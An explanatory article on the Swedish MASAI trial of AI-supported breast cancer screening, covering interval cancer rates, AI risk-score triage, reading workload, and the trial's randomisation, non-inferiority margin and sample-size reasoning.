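# The Swedish randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening (MASAI)

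## Breast screening and the cancers found between screens

MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) is a Swedish randomised trial of AI in breast cancer screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, its researchers assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read either by radiologists with AI support or, as usual, by two radiologists without AI. The final analysis, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), compared the rates of interval cancers, which are breast cancers found between one screening and the next. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. The rate was 12% lower with AI support, but the difference was not statistically significant, as the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial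 did meet the criterion its researchers had set in advance, which was to show that AI support does not raise the interval cancer rate by 20% or more.

### From invitation to result

A screening mammogram is a breast X-ray for women who feel healthy. According to *Breast screening*, a page from 1177, Sweden's public health-advice service, the examiner presses each breast in turn between two plates and takes two or three images of it. The visit takes about half an hour, and a letter with the result follows after a few weeks.

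Swedish regions must offer mammography screening free of charge every 18 to 24 months to all women aged 40 to 74. Almost one million women a year receive an invitation and 78% attend, according to the National Board of Health and Welfare's *National performance assessment of breast cancer screening with mammography* (2022), and about 60% of the country's breast cancers are found through screening. The interval is 18 months for women under 55 and 24 months for older women, according to *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (Lång, Hofvind and colleagues, 2021).

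Sweden starts screening early by European standards. The European Commission's current *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* strongly recommend screening at ages 50 to 69, preferably every two years. They recommend it less strongly at 45 to 49 and 70 to 74, and weakly recommend against it at 40 to 44. The median age in MASAI was just under 54, so a good part of the trial's evidence comes from women who would barely have reached the starting age for screening in some other countries.

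### Why two radiologists read each examination

In European programmes two radiologists commonly read every mammogram, a practice called double reading. If neither sees anything suspicious, the woman gets a letter telling her so. If they disagree, either a third reader decides whether to recall her (arbitration) or radiologists go through the images again together and decide in a consensus meeting. Recall means calling her back for further tests, such as more images, an ultrasound scan or a biopsy. A recall that does not lead to a cancer diagnosis is a false positive.

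Programmes differ in how easily a case reaches the meeting. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (Moshina, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) describes the Norwegian programme, in which each radiologist scores each breast from 1 (negative) to 5 (highly suspicious). A score of 2 or higher from either radiologist sends the case to the meeting.

The evidence for using a second reader is older and more limited than its place in European practice might suggest. For the European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019), an expert panel pooled three studies, all from the era of film mammography, in which screening found 83% of cancers with two readers and 75% with one. Using other cohort studies, the panel estimated that double reading finds 37 more cancers per 100,000 mammograms, with 48 fewer interval cancers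 and 443 more false positives, though the true difference in false positives could be zero. Ten of the twenty voting members called the benefit small and nine called it moderate. The panel also noted that a second reader adds more where the readers have less experience.

In MASAI's AI-supported reading, only one radiologist reads the examinations that the AI rates as less suspicious. In the cohort studies there were 172 interval cancers per 100,000 mammograms with two readers and 220 with one. A programme that simply dropped the second reader could therefore expect about 28% more interval cancers, and the AI has to offset that increase to match reading by two radiologists. The MASAI researchers had agreed to accept an increase of up to 20%.

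The push to drop a reader comes from a shortage of radiologists. Judging by attendance figures, Swedish screening involves about 1.5 million readings a year, and the National Board of Health and Welfare found that the vast majority of mammography units were short of breast radiologists. Staff shortages in Swedish screening have drawn attention since the 1990s.

### Interval cancer and late-stage cancer

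An interval cancer is a breast cancer that screening did not find and that is diagnosed before the woman's next screening round. Typically, the woman has noticed a lump or some other change and gone to a doctor. Women who have reached the upper age limit have no next round, so the MASAI researchers also counted cancers diagnosed within two years of the last scheduled screening.

Interval cancers make up a substantial share of breast cancers in women who attend screening. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, a study of a whole Danish region from 2014 to 2018, covered 2,033 breast cancers, of which 27.4% were interval cancers. Comparisons between countries need care because definitions vary and programmes with longer gaps between rounds have more interval cancers. Norwegian researchers, for example, count a cancer that appears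 6 to 24 months after a false positive as an interval cancer. The two groups of a randomised trial are easier to compare because they share the same definitions and invitations.

A cancer counts as an interval cancer because of when it was found, while its stage depends on how large it was and how far it had spread by then. News reports of the MASAI result used the phrase "late diagnoses", which can confuse the two. Many interval cancers are small. Of the 119 interval cancers from eastern Switzerland in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), 41% were stage I or in situ (still confined to the ducts or lobules where they began), 36% were stage II, 13% stage III and 9% stage IV (spread to distant organs). The published rates in MASAI imply about 175 interval cancers across the two groups, of which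 86 were T2+, meaning larger than 20 mm or in a more advanced size category. So a 12% fall in interval cancers, even if it is real, does not mean a 12% fall in advanced disease.

Interval cancers have a worse outlook on average than cancers found at screening. They tend to be of higher grade and stage, and more of them are aggressive subtypes. In a study by Lång and colleagues of 429 Swedish women with interval cancer, 35 (8%) had died of the disease or had stage IV cancer after three to nine years of follow-up.

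### One thousand women

An invented example makes the standard measures easier to follow. Suppose 1,000 women attend screening. The radiologists recall 30 of them, of whom 6 turn out to have cancer and 24 do not. Before the next round, 2 of the remaining women receive a breast cancer diagnosis. (The numbers are close to those that Lång and colleagues give for southern Sweden.)

Sensitivity is the number of screen-detected cancers divided by the total of screen-detected and interval cancers. Here that is 6 / (6 + 2), or 75%. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the radiologists do not recall. Of the 992 women without cancer, 24 had a false positive, so specificity is 968 / 992, or 97.6%.

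Suppose a new way of reading the same images finds 7 cancers instead of 6. Whether finding the extra cancer helps the woman who has it depends on how the tumour would have developed if it had not been found then.

- It might have caused a lump 14 months later. Screening has then found it 14 months before symptoms would have, and this gain is called the lead time. There is now one interval cancer instead of two, and sensitivity is 7 / 8, or 87.5%.
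- It might have grown so slowly that symptoms were four years away. The next screening round would probably have found it anyway. The number of interval cancers stays at two, and sensitivity is 7 / 9, or 78%.
- It might never have caused symptoms or death at all. Finding it is overdiagnosis, and the woman has treatment that she did not need. The arithmetic is the same as for the slow tumour: two interval cancers and a sensitivity of 78%.

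Sensitivity rises in all of these cases, including the one in which screening has only done harm. The interval cancer rate falls only if the extra cancer would have surfaced before the next round. The rate is therefore a much better test of whether a new method finds cancers that matter, although it doesn't capture the benefit of catching a slow-growing cancer early.

Swedish authorities have already applied this reasoning to tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography that finds more cancers than the ordinary kind. In *Screening för bröstcancer* (2023), the National Board of Health and Welfare (Socialstyrelsen) declined to recommend a switch to tomosynthesis, partly because the studies taken together showed no drop in interval cancers. The agency also estimates that screening as a whole lowers deaths from breast cancer by 16 to 25%, but that a small number of women lose part or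 all of a breast because of a cancer that would never have troubled them.

### What radiologists see when they look again

Every interval cancer lowers the measured sensitivity of screening, including those that no reader could have found. To learn how many could have been found, radiologists go back to the last screening images of women with interval cancer and look at the place where the tumour later appeared. They sort the cancers into three groups. A missed cancer, called a false negative in the technical literature, was clear enough that the readers should have recalled the woman. A cancer with minimal signs left a trace that is visible in hindsight, but so faint that not recalling the woman was not an error. Cancers in the third group were not visible at all.

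Better reading can prevent missed cancers and some of those with minimal signs, but it cannot find a tumour that does not show on the mammogram. Some tumours are not visible at one screen and grow into a lump before the next, and others are hidden by dense breast tissue. About half of the women in the Swedish programme have dense breasts, compared with 80% of the women with interval cancer in the study by Lång and colleagues. Finding such cancers in time requires shorter intervals or a different examination, such as magnetic resonance imaging, which still misses some.

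Three reviews have combined this second look with an AI system's assessment of the same images.

| | Southern Sweden | Eastern Switzerland | Bergen, Norway |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interval cancers reviewed | 429 | 119 | 46 |
| Type of image | Ordinary mammogram | Ordinary mammogram | Tomosynthesis |
| Missed | 56 (13%) | 37 (31%), "potentially missed" | 8 (17%) |
| Minimal signs | 113 (26%) | No separate category | 19 (41%) |
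| Not visible | 260 (61%) | 82 (69%) | 19 (41%) |
| Judged findable, and AI mark in the right place | 83 (19%) | Not assessed | 10 (22%) |

The share of missed cancers depends heavily on how radiologists conduct the review. Moshina and colleagues cite a range of 4 to 40% in earlier work. Radiologists find it easier to see something suspicious when they know that every woman under review developed cancer, and where. The Norwegian reviewers had the later diagnostic images and biopsy results. The two Swedish reviewers looked at the screening images first to limit hindsight, but they too reviewed only interval cancers. Subelack and colleagues did the most to limit hindsight, by not telling their three radiologists where the cancers were and by mixing in 90 normal examinations. They still reported the highest share, probably because they counted as "potentially missed" any case the panel would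 have sent for further tests, including some that the other reviewers would have classed as minimal signs.

Of the 37 women in the Swiss records with a potentially missed cancer, 15 had gone on to further tests after the original screening, some including a biopsy, but the tests had not led to a cancer diagnosis. Whatever went wrong in those cases happened after the mammograms were read. The remaining 22 cancers, or 18% of the 119, were ones the panel would have investigated and the programme had not.

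The Swedish study is the largest of the three, and it predates the trial. Three of its authors, Lång, Hofvind and Ingvar Andersson, later worked on MASAI, and another was from ScreenPoint Medical, which makes the AI system they tested. The software rates each examination from 1 to 10 for suspicion of cancer and marks the suspicious spots. It gave the top score to 143 of the 429 examinations. In 96 of those, the reviewers could see the cancer in retrospect, and in 83 of the 96 the software had also marked the right place. Those 83 examinations are the basis for the estimate that AI could have helped to prevent up to 19% of the interval cancers.

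This figure is an upper limit because about one screening examination in ten gets the top score by design, and only about 44 in 1,000 of those contain a cancer. Radiologists cannot recall one woman in ten, so they would have had to pick out the right ones from many false alarms. The share falls to 11% with a cut-off that flags 4% of women, which is closer to the actual recall rate of about 3%, and to 5% with a cut-off that flags 1%. Lång and colleagues called their result a theoretical estimate and the potential reduction modest. They also noted that 8 of the 35 women who had died or had stage IV disease were among the 83.

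The Norwegian figure of 22% comes from a newer version of the same software and is based on only 46 cancers, so it could easily be several points off in either direction. The software put its most suspicious mark in the right place in 16 cases and in the wrong place in 11. The 11 included two missed cancers that the reviewers considered obvious.

It is unclear whether AI can pick up cancers that radiologists cannot see even in hindsight. Subelack and colleagues suggest that it can in some cases, because their system, a different product that scores from 0 to 100, gave 50 or more to 13.4% of the cancers in which the panel saw nothing. But according to the reference figures in the same paper, 13.4% of women without breast cancer also score that high, so at that cut-off the system flagged these cancers no more often than it flags healthy women. The system in the Norwegian review correctly marked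 just one of the 19 cancers that were not visible, though Moshina and colleagues report that an earlier version correctly marked 37 of 120 such cancers on ordinary mammograms. Even when a mark is correct, a radiologist who sees nothing there would still have to trust it enough to recall the woman.

The reviews thus imply that AI could prevent at most about a fifth of interval cancers through better reading, and fewer at realistic recall rates. But a programme may also miss some cancers by sending fewer examinations to a second radiologist. A reduction of around 12% is about the most anyone could reasonably have hoped for from MASAI, and an effect of that size is hard to tell from chance when only about 175 women in the trial had an interval cancer.

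## Reading a mammogram with AI support, step by step

The MASAI researchers used a risk score from the AI software to decide whether one or two radiologists would read each examination, a sorting step known as triage. The same software also marked suspicious spots on the images for the radiologists. Together, the scores and marks had to make up for the second readings that triage removed.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a mammogram from the trial that shows a small mass with spikes radiating from its edge. The software gave the examination a risk score of 10. The radiologists first read the images without the software's marks, then switched the marks on and saw a red circle around the mass. They recalled the woman, who had an invasive cancer 5 mm across that had not reached the lymph nodes.

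The visit is the same for the woman with or without AI, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, because AI is used only when radiologists read the images. In the trial, the hospital's image archive randomly assigned each new examination to the AI-supported group or the control group. It sent only the AI-supported group's images to Transpara 1.7.0, software from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical.

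### From image to risk score

Transpara is a convolutional neural network, a model that slides small filters across an image in many layers. The first layers respond to simple features such as edges and bright specks, and later layers combine these into larger patterns. The developers train the network on images for which they know the answer, adjusting the filters until its output fits those answers, rather than writing rules for what a cancer looks like.

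ScreenPoint trained and tested the software on more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries, according to the trial's first report, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023). The examinations include more than 10,000 cancers with annotations based on biopsy results. Some annotations mark cancers that were visible on earlier mammograms but that radiologists missed, so the network was trained partly on the kind of image that precedes an interval cancer. The details of the training data are a trade secret, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026), a German study of the same algorithm. Outsiders therefore can't check how well the data represent the women of a particular country.

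In 2021 ScreenPoint submitted test results for this version to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in a summary that the regulatory consultancy Innolitics reproduces. The company ran the software on 9,122 examinations that had not been used to develop it, 1,240 of them with cancer. On ordinary mammograms the software located 94.7% of the cancers that showed as calcifications (specks of calcium), with 0.11 false marks per image, and 92.6% of those that showed as soft-tissue changes, with 0.17. A standard examination has four images, so at those settings a woman without cancer would get about one false mark on average.

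The usual summary measure for such tests is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen examination with cancer scores higher than a randomly chosen one without. ScreenPoint reported an AUC of 0.949 for ordinary mammograms. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested version 1.7 on 117,709 Norwegian screening examinations and found the same AUC for screen-detected cancers. The AUC fell to 0.908 when interval cancers were included. Of the screen-detected cancers, 87% received a score of 10, compared with only 45% of the interval cancers, many of which leave little or no trace on the earlier mammogram.

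The software rates each suspicious region on a scale that ends at 98. The highest rating in any of the images sets the score for the whole examination, as Lyth, Gialias and colleagues (2025) explain in *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis*, a study of costs. In the German study, a single region rated 60 or higher was enough to give the examination a score of 10, and several regions with lower ratings could not add up to a 10.

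The score leaves out some information that a radiologist can use. *Performance of an Artificial Intelligence Support System on Screening Mammography Cases* reports that the closely related version 1.7.1 does not use a woman's earlier mammograms, which a radiologist can compare with the new images. The software also has no information about symptoms. In the AI-supported group, 169 of the 1,110 recalls were for something the woman had reported, such as a lump.

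### Why 7.2% of women scored 10

The risk score is a ranking, so a score of 5 does not mean a 5% or 50% chance of cancer. ScreenPoint set the cut-offs so that about a tenth of mammograms from women without cancer would fall at each score from 1 to 10. A score of 10 means the mammogram looks more suspicious than about 90% of the normal ones in the company's reference material.

The researchers expected about 10% of the women to get the top score and be placed in the high-risk group, according to the trial's public registration, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), but only 3,800 of 53,043 (7.2%) did. Other scores were also unevenly distributed. Among the first 40,000 women in the AI-supported group, 21.0% scored 1, about twice the intended share, and each score from 4 upwards went to less than a tenth of the women.

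Neither trial report explains the shortfall. The cut-offs come from the manufacturer's reference mammograms, and the shares will be right only where the women and the machines resemble those behind the reference material. The women in MASAI were fairly young, and a single model of mammography machine, from GE, took all the images. Other programmes have had different shares at the top score:

- Norway had 10.1% with version 1.7, among women aged 50 to 69 and with Siemens machines.
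- The German study had 8.0%, among women with an average age of 59. Lehnen and colleagues had not recalibrated the software.
- A clinic in Australia had 10.6% among women attending for the first time, according to *Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms*.

Age can't be the whole explanation, because the German women were older than the Swedish women and their figure was also below 10%. The make of machine and the way it processes images are plausible causes, but these studies differ in too many ways to isolate one.

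The whole-number scores are based on a continuous score. To identify the most suspicious 1%, the researchers checked how the continuous score was distributed in the screening population, then set their own cut-off of 9.8. This selected 655 women, or 1.2%, which was much closer to the target than the share selected by the manufacturer's cut-off for a score of 10.

### One reader or two

One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The image archive had separate worklists for single and double reading, and it labelled the top 1% "10H", for extra high risk, in the double-reading list.

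The FDA cleared Transpara as a reading aid, with a warning that doctors should not base decisions on the software alone. In MASAI, a radiologist still read every examination, but whether a second radiologist also read it depended only on Transpara's score.

Sixteen breast radiologists at one unit in Malmö read the mammograms, and all but two had more than five years of experience. Only those with more than two years could read alone, which excluded one of the sixteen. When two radiologists read the same mammogram, the second could see the first one's conclusion. This is normal practice in the region, but it makes the second reading less independent than in Norway, where the two readers score the images separately.

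Any reader in either group, including a radiologist reading alone, could refer a difficult examination to a consensus meeting or ask for new images if the quality was poor. The researchers had worried that the AI-supported group would need more meetings, because there would be AI marks to discuss and because single readers might feel less sure of themselves. But the rates were similar, with 3.8% of examinations going to a meeting in the AI-supported group and 3.7% in the control group.

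Lång and colleagues broke down the results by score for the first 39,996 women in the AI-supported group.

| Risk score | Radiologists | Marks available | Women | Recalls | Cancers found | Women per cancer found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–7 | One | No | 30,464 | 259 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | One | Yes | 6,351 | 181 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 (including 10H) | Two | Yes | 2,875 | 416 | 208 | 14 |
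| 10H only | Two | Yes | 490 | 189 | 136 | 4 |
| No score | Two | No | 306 | 5 | 0 | – |

Examinations with a score of 10 contained 85% of the cancers the radiologists found. This percentage makes triage look a little better than it is, because cancers that the single reader missed at low scores are not in the table. They would turn up later, as interval cancers or at the next screening.

According to the European Commission's figures for double reading, a second reader adds about a tenth to the number of cancers found. Single reading found 36 cancers in the examinations scored 1 to 9, so a second reading might have found about four more, but it would have required another 36,815 readings by radiologists. This estimate is rough because the single readers in MASAI had AI support and those in the older studies did not. Still, it shows why the researchers chose these examinations as the ones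 to read only once.

### Why the score comes first and the marks last

The radiologists could see the risk score in the worklist and on the monitor from the start. Marks were available only for scores of 8 to 10 and stayed hidden until the radiologist switched them on. Radiologists were instructed to do this only after reading the images without the marks.

Lång and colleagues limited the marks to these examinations because too many could disturb the reading or lead to more false positives. Older computer-aided detection, which also marked suspicious spots, had increased false positives. In a 2007 evaluation that Lång and colleagues cite, clinics that introduced it found about a third more in situ cancers, which could have been due to chance, and no increase in invasive cancers.

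Keeping the marks until last probably serves a similar purpose. A radiologist who sees a circle at once may concentrate on it and search the rest of the breast less carefully. After going through the images, the radiologist can use the marks to check for anything overlooked. The software doesn't require this order. According to ScreenPoint's FDA summary, radiologists may view the marks at any time during reading, so in MASAI the order depended on them following the instruction.

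The researchers showed the score early because they wanted it to influence the reading. In ordinary screening, radiologists find cancer in about 5 women in 1,000, and people who search for something rare tend to miss it more often. Lång and colleagues cite a study of this effect in breast screening, *If you don't find it often, you often don't find it*, by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe. Among examinations with a score of 10, one in 14 led to a cancer diagnosis. Knowing this should make a radiologist look harder at those examinations and recall women more readily, while a low score should make the radiologist less ready to recall a woman over a doubtful finding. Hernström and colleagues call this a "beneficial bias".

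A comparison with Norway suggests that the score influenced the radiologists. In the Norwegian data, two radiologists had read every examination without AI, and the researchers added the scores afterwards. False positives made up 2.2% of examinations with scores of 1 to 9 and 6.5% of those with a score of 10, about three times as much. In the AI-supported group of MASAI, the shares were 1.1% and 7.2%, a more than sixfold difference. The Norwegian figures exclude women recalled for symptoms, who mostly had lower scores in MASAI, so a like-for-like comparison would widen the contrast. Some of the contrast must come from the triage itself, though, because one reader produces fewer false positives than two whether or not a score is on the screen.

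In the AI-supported group, 1.5% of women had a false positive, compared with 1.4% in the control group. In their first report, Lång and colleagues interpreted the similar rates as a sign that the radiologists were not trusting the software too much. But the similar rates are evidence only against excessive trust in high scores. A radiologist who relied too heavily on low scores would miss cancers, which the false-positive rate doesn't measure.

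The trial also can't separate the effects of the score, the marks and the double reading, because the AI-supported group had all three. A programme that adopted the triage but hid the scores, for example, might not get the same results.

### The examinations labelled 10H

The radiologists had instructions to recall every woman whose examination carried the 10H label, unless the finding was an obvious false positive. They recalled 38.9% of these women (about 255 of 655).

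So the radiologists applied the exception to most of the 655 women. Recalling all of them would have added about 400 recalls to the group's 1,110 and raised the recall rate from 2.1% to 2.8%. Hernström and colleagues see the low figure as evidence that the method depends heavily on radiologists' willingness to dismiss what the software flags.

In the first report, 136 of the 189 women recalled with a 10H label (72%) had cancer, compared with 28% of all recalled women in the AI-supported group. Their cancers made up more than half of those found with AI support and came from 1.2% of the examinations. Radiologists can also use the label to read these examinations first and shorten the wait for the women most likely to have cancer.

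It is harder to say whether the dismissals were right. In the first report, the radiologists had dismissed 301 women with the label, and the two years of follow-up that would show which of them had cancer were not yet over. Some of them probably had cancer. In the earlier Swedish review of interval cancers, a cut-off that flagged 1% of women included 5% of the interval cancers. The AI-supported group in MASAI had 82 interval cancers, so the same share would mean about four women whom the software had placed in the top 1% and the radiologists had cleared. Recalling everyone with the label might have caught those cancers, but it would have meant roughly 100 extra recalls for each.

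### Examinations without a score

The software gave no score for 368 women (0.7%) in the AI-supported group. It failed to process the images of 342 of them. The other 26 came back for new images because the first ones were not good enough. The image archive treated the new images as a separate examination and randomly assigned these women again, this time to the group without AI. The researchers still counted them in their original group.

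All 368 women had standard double reading. The table above includes 306 such women from the first part of the trial. The radiologists recalled five of them and found no cancers.

Failures can be much more common elsewhere. At the Australian clinic, the software could not score 296 of 7,829 examinations (3.8%) for technical reasons. Three of the women affected had a cancer that screening found, and two more had an interval cancer. A service that relies on triage therefore needs a rule for examinations without a score, and enough radiologists to read them twice. If the system treated a missing score as a low one, these examinations would get neither AI support nor a second reader.

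### What the 44% reduction counts

Hernström and colleagues report 61,248 screen readings in the AI-supported group, 44.2% fewer than the 109,692 in the control group. In the first report, Lång and colleagues define the workload as the sum of all readings, including those at consensus meetings. Two radiologists attend each meeting, so it should count as two readings. If it does, one can reconstruct the totals from the published figures.

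| | AI-supported group | Control group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First readings | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Second readings | 4,168 (3,800 with a score of 10 and 368 without a score) | 52,872 |
| Readings at consensus meetings | 4,046 (2 × 2,023) | 3,916 (2 × 1,958) |
| Reconstructed total | 61,257 | 109,660 |
| Reported total | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The reconstructed total is 9 readings too high for one group and 32 too low for the other, and these differences are negligible. For the first report, the same method gives 39,996 + 2,875 + 306 + (2 × 1,584) = 46,345 readings in the AI-supported group, which is exactly the published number. So readings were almost certainly defined this way.

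Nearly all of the saving comes from second readings, which fell from 52,872 to 4,168. Dropping them altogether but keeping the meetings would have given a reduction of 48%, so reading the most suspicious examinations twice lowered the saving by only about four percentage points. Fewer women than expected had a score of 10, but this made little difference. If the share had been 10%, as planned, there would have been about 1,500 more second readings and the reduction would have been 43%.

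The researchers counted readings but did not measure how long they took. Lång and colleagues estimated the time by assuming that a radiologist reads 50 examinations an hour. On that assumption, the 48,444 readings saved in the whole trial come to about 970 hours. But radiologists at the university hospital in Linköping read only 29 examinations an hour, according to Lyth and colleagues, and at that pace the saving would be about 1,670 hours.

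Both estimates treat every reading as equally long, which is unlikely. The readings that triage removes are second readings of the less suspicious examinations, and many of them are probably quick. If, for example, each reading of an examination with a score of 10 and each reading at a consensus meeting took three times as long as any other reading, total reading time would fall by about 36%. Switching on and checking the marks also takes time, but radiologists may read faster when they know that a score is low. A clinic would have to time its own readers to find out how many radiologist hours it would save.

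## How the trial assigned, followed and counted the women

Saving radiologists' time is worthwhile only if it doesn't lead to more missed cancers. To check this, the MASAI researchers randomly assigned each woman to have her mammograms read either with or without AI. This let them compare interval cancers, which surface between screening rounds. A paired study, in which radiologists read the same mammograms both ways and count the cancers found each way, would be simpler and need fewer women, but it couldn't make this comparison. Radiologists would recall a woman if either reading raised suspicion, so nobody could observe whether her cancer would have surfaced before the next round if she'd had only the reading that missed it.

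### Who took part

The researchers registered the trial on 9 April 2021 and recruited women from 12 April 2021 to 7 December 2022. The women attended four screening sites in south-west Sweden: Malmö, Lund, Landskrona and Trelleborg. A single unit in Malmö read all the mammograms and carried out the further tests on recalled women, so MASAI is in practice a single-centre trial. In their first report, Lång and colleagues call this the trial's main limitation.

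Any woman due for screening could take part, including women screened annually because of earlier breast cancer or a moderate hereditary risk (an 18 to 29% lifetime risk of the disease), some of whom continue until they are 80. The trial had no exclusion criteria, so the participants closely resemble the women a Swedish clinic sees. But including women with different screening schedules meant that the time in which an interval cancer could appear varied from about 12 to 24 months. Random assignment spreads these differences evenly between the groups, so the comparison is fair, but the rates themselves are specific to this mix of ages and intervals.

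The Swedish Ethical Review Authority waived written consent. Women learned about the trial from the invitation letter and a text-message reminder, with a link to a website in Swedish and English, and those who didn't want to take part had to say so at the visit. Only 172 of 106,106 women (about one in 600) did. Trials that require written consent usually lose many more people, and those who remain tend to be healthier than average. But the low number of refusals doesn't show that all the other women decided to take part, because some probably never read the information, especially if they knew neither language well.

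The researchers did not record race or ethnicity, so they cannot check whether the method worked equally well across ethnic groups.

### Assignment after the images were taken

Once the radiographer had taken a woman's mammogram, the image archive used a pseudo-random number generator to assign her to one of the two groups with equal probability. Because the mammogram came first, the radiographer could not steer a worried patient towards two readers or take more trouble over the images in one group, and no one could drop out between assignment and screening. The two groups ended up almost the same size, with median ages of 53.8 and 53.7.

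Neither the women nor the radiographers knew who was in which group. It matters that the women didn't know, because an interval cancer is usually found when a woman notices a change and decides to see a doctor. A woman who knew that only one radiologist had read her mammogram might check her breasts more often or see a doctor sooner, and her cancer would then be more likely to count as an interval cancer.

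The researchers did not run the AI on the control group's images during the trial, so its scores could not influence ordinary reading and bias the comparison. The trial data therefore cannot show how many of the control group's interval cancers the AI would have flagged.

### Radiologists who knew the group, and rolled dice

The radiologists knew which group they were reading for because the screen showed a risk score. This is the weakest part of the masking. A radiologist who believes in the new method might read more carefully when using it, and so might one who is nervous about reading alone. Some of that extra care would persist in routine use, but some may come from taking part in a trial.

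The researchers had each radiologist roll a six-sided die before each session, so that radiologists could not choose which group to read for. A 1, 2 or 3 meant the control group, and a 4, 5 or 6 meant the AI-supported group. If the radiologists had chosen for themselves, the keenest or most skilled might have read mostly for one group. The sixteen radiologists differed in experience and in how many examinations they read a year. Twelve read at least 5,000, three read 1,000 to 3,000, and one read about 700.

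The die balanced the number of reading sessions between the groups, but the control group needed about 1.8 times as many readings. If radiologists had spent equal time on each group and read at the same pace, the control list would have kept growing. Lång and colleagues do not explain how this was avoided, so it's hard to know whether radiologists read the control examinations in longer sessions or under more time pressure.

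Using the same radiologists in both groups removes differences in skill between two sets of readers, but reading with AI could change how they read without it. This could happen in two ways, which the trial can't distinguish. Radiologists might learn from the AI marks what to look for and do better without them, which would shrink the difference between the groups. They might instead come to rely on the marks and do worse without them, which would make AI support look better than it is.

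### Counting by assigned group

The researchers counted every woman in the group to which the archive first assigned her, however her mammogram was then read. This preserves the balance created by random assignment and includes the AI method's technical failures in its results, as a clinic would have to.

In most trials, counting participants by assigned group is the cautious choice, because any who receive the other group's method make the groups more alike and a benefit harder to show. In a trial designed to show that a new method is *not worse*, that similarity makes success more likely. But in MASAI, the women without an AI score, who had ordinary double reading, made up only 0.7% of the AI-supported group, too few to matter.

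Of the 105,934 women assigned, the researchers analysed 105,915. They left out the other 19 under rules that excluded women who needed new images and did not come back for them, and women recalled for swollen lymph nodes who turned out to have lymphoma, which is not breast cancer.

To find the cancers, the researchers matched the participants against the cancer registry. Registration lags behind diagnosis, so for the first analysis they also checked the records of every recalled woman and confirmed each cancer from tissue samples. A woman with an interval cancer may not have been recalled, so the registry is much more important for the main result. For that result, the researchers waited until all participants had been followed for at least two years. If the registry missed some cancers, for example in women who had moved away, it would probably have missed them in both groups alike, which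 would lower both rates without favouring either method.

### What "non-inferior" means

AI support has the advantage of requiring fewer readings, but a screening programme needs to know whether it leads to too many missed cancers. An ordinary trial would be a poor way to find out. It starts from the assumption that two methods are equally good and tests whether the data contradict it. If they don't, the methods may be equally good, or the trial may have been too small to reveal a difference.

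A non-inferiority trial starts by assuming that the new method is unacceptably worse, and the data have to rule this out. The researchers must define "unacceptably worse" beforehand. In MASAI, it meant an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher with AI support, which is a proportion ratio (the rate in the AI-supported group divided by the rate in the control group) above 1.20. The test depends on the upper end of the ratio's 95% confidence interval, as these invented results show.

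| 95% confidence interval for the ratio | Conclusion |
| --- | --- |
| 0.70 to 0.95 | AI support lowers the rate, and is superior |
| 0.80 to 1.15 | Non-inferior: the rate may be lower or higher, but not by as much as 20% higher |
| 0.90 to 1.30 | Non-inferiority not shown: the rate could be 30% higher |

The researchers also planned to test for superiority. According to the registration, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)*, the reduction had to be both clinically and statistically significant.

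The 20% margin is a value judgement, which the researchers justified by weighing interval cancers against workload. The control group had 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women, so a 20% increase would be 0.35 per 1,000, or about one more interval cancer for every 2,800 women. AI support saved 48,444 readings among 53,043 women. At the limit of what the researchers were prepared to accept, a programme would therefore save about 2,600 readings for each additional interval cancer. That trade-off might be reasonable, depending on how radiologists used the time saved, for example if they shortened the wait for women with symptoms.

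The margin looks generous compared with what the second reader is thought to contribute. By the European Commission panel's estimate, going without the second reader would mean 48 more interval cancers per 100,000 mammograms, while the 20% increase allowed by the margin would mean 34 more. These figures are shaky, but if they are right, AI-supported reading could lose about 70% of the second reader's benefit and still fall within the margin. Researchers running non-inferiority trials of drugs usually try to choose a margin that preserves more of the standard treatment's benefit than that.

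### Why 100,000 women

The margin was generous, but the test was still hard to pass because interval cancers are so rare. Lång and colleagues expected that enrolling 100,000 women would give them at least an 80% chance (the trial's power) of showing that the ratio was no higher than 1.2. AuntMinnieEurope's *Swedish group investigates how AI can enhance breast screening* reported the enrolment target when the trial launched. The researchers based the calculation on the interval cancer rate in the existing programme, but they state neither that rate nor the true effect of AI that they assumed. A standard approximation gives a good idea of the effect they must have assumed.

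At a rate of 1.8 interval cancers per 1,000 women, close to the control group's actual rate, each group of 50,000 would have about 90. The uncertainty in the ratio of the two rates depends almost entirely on these two counts, and the standard error of the ratio's logarithm is √(1/90 + 1/90), or 0.149. The 95% confidence interval runs from the ratio divided by 1.34 to the ratio multiplied by 1.34, where 1.34 is e^(1.96 × 0.149).

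If both groups had had exactly 90 interval cancers, the ratio would have been 1.00, with a confidence interval from 0.75 to 1.34. The trial would have failed, because the upper end had to be below 1.20. That required an observed ratio of about 0.89 or less, so the AI-supported group needed at least 11% fewer interval cancers to be declared no worse.

If AI support made no difference, a trial of this size had less than a one in four chance of passing its test. For an 80% chance, AI support had to lower the interval cancer rate by a little over 20%. The researchers must have been counting on a substantial benefit, unless they planned with a looser test than the one they finally used. This was optimistic, since the earlier Swedish review had estimated that AI could prevent at most 19% of interval cancers.

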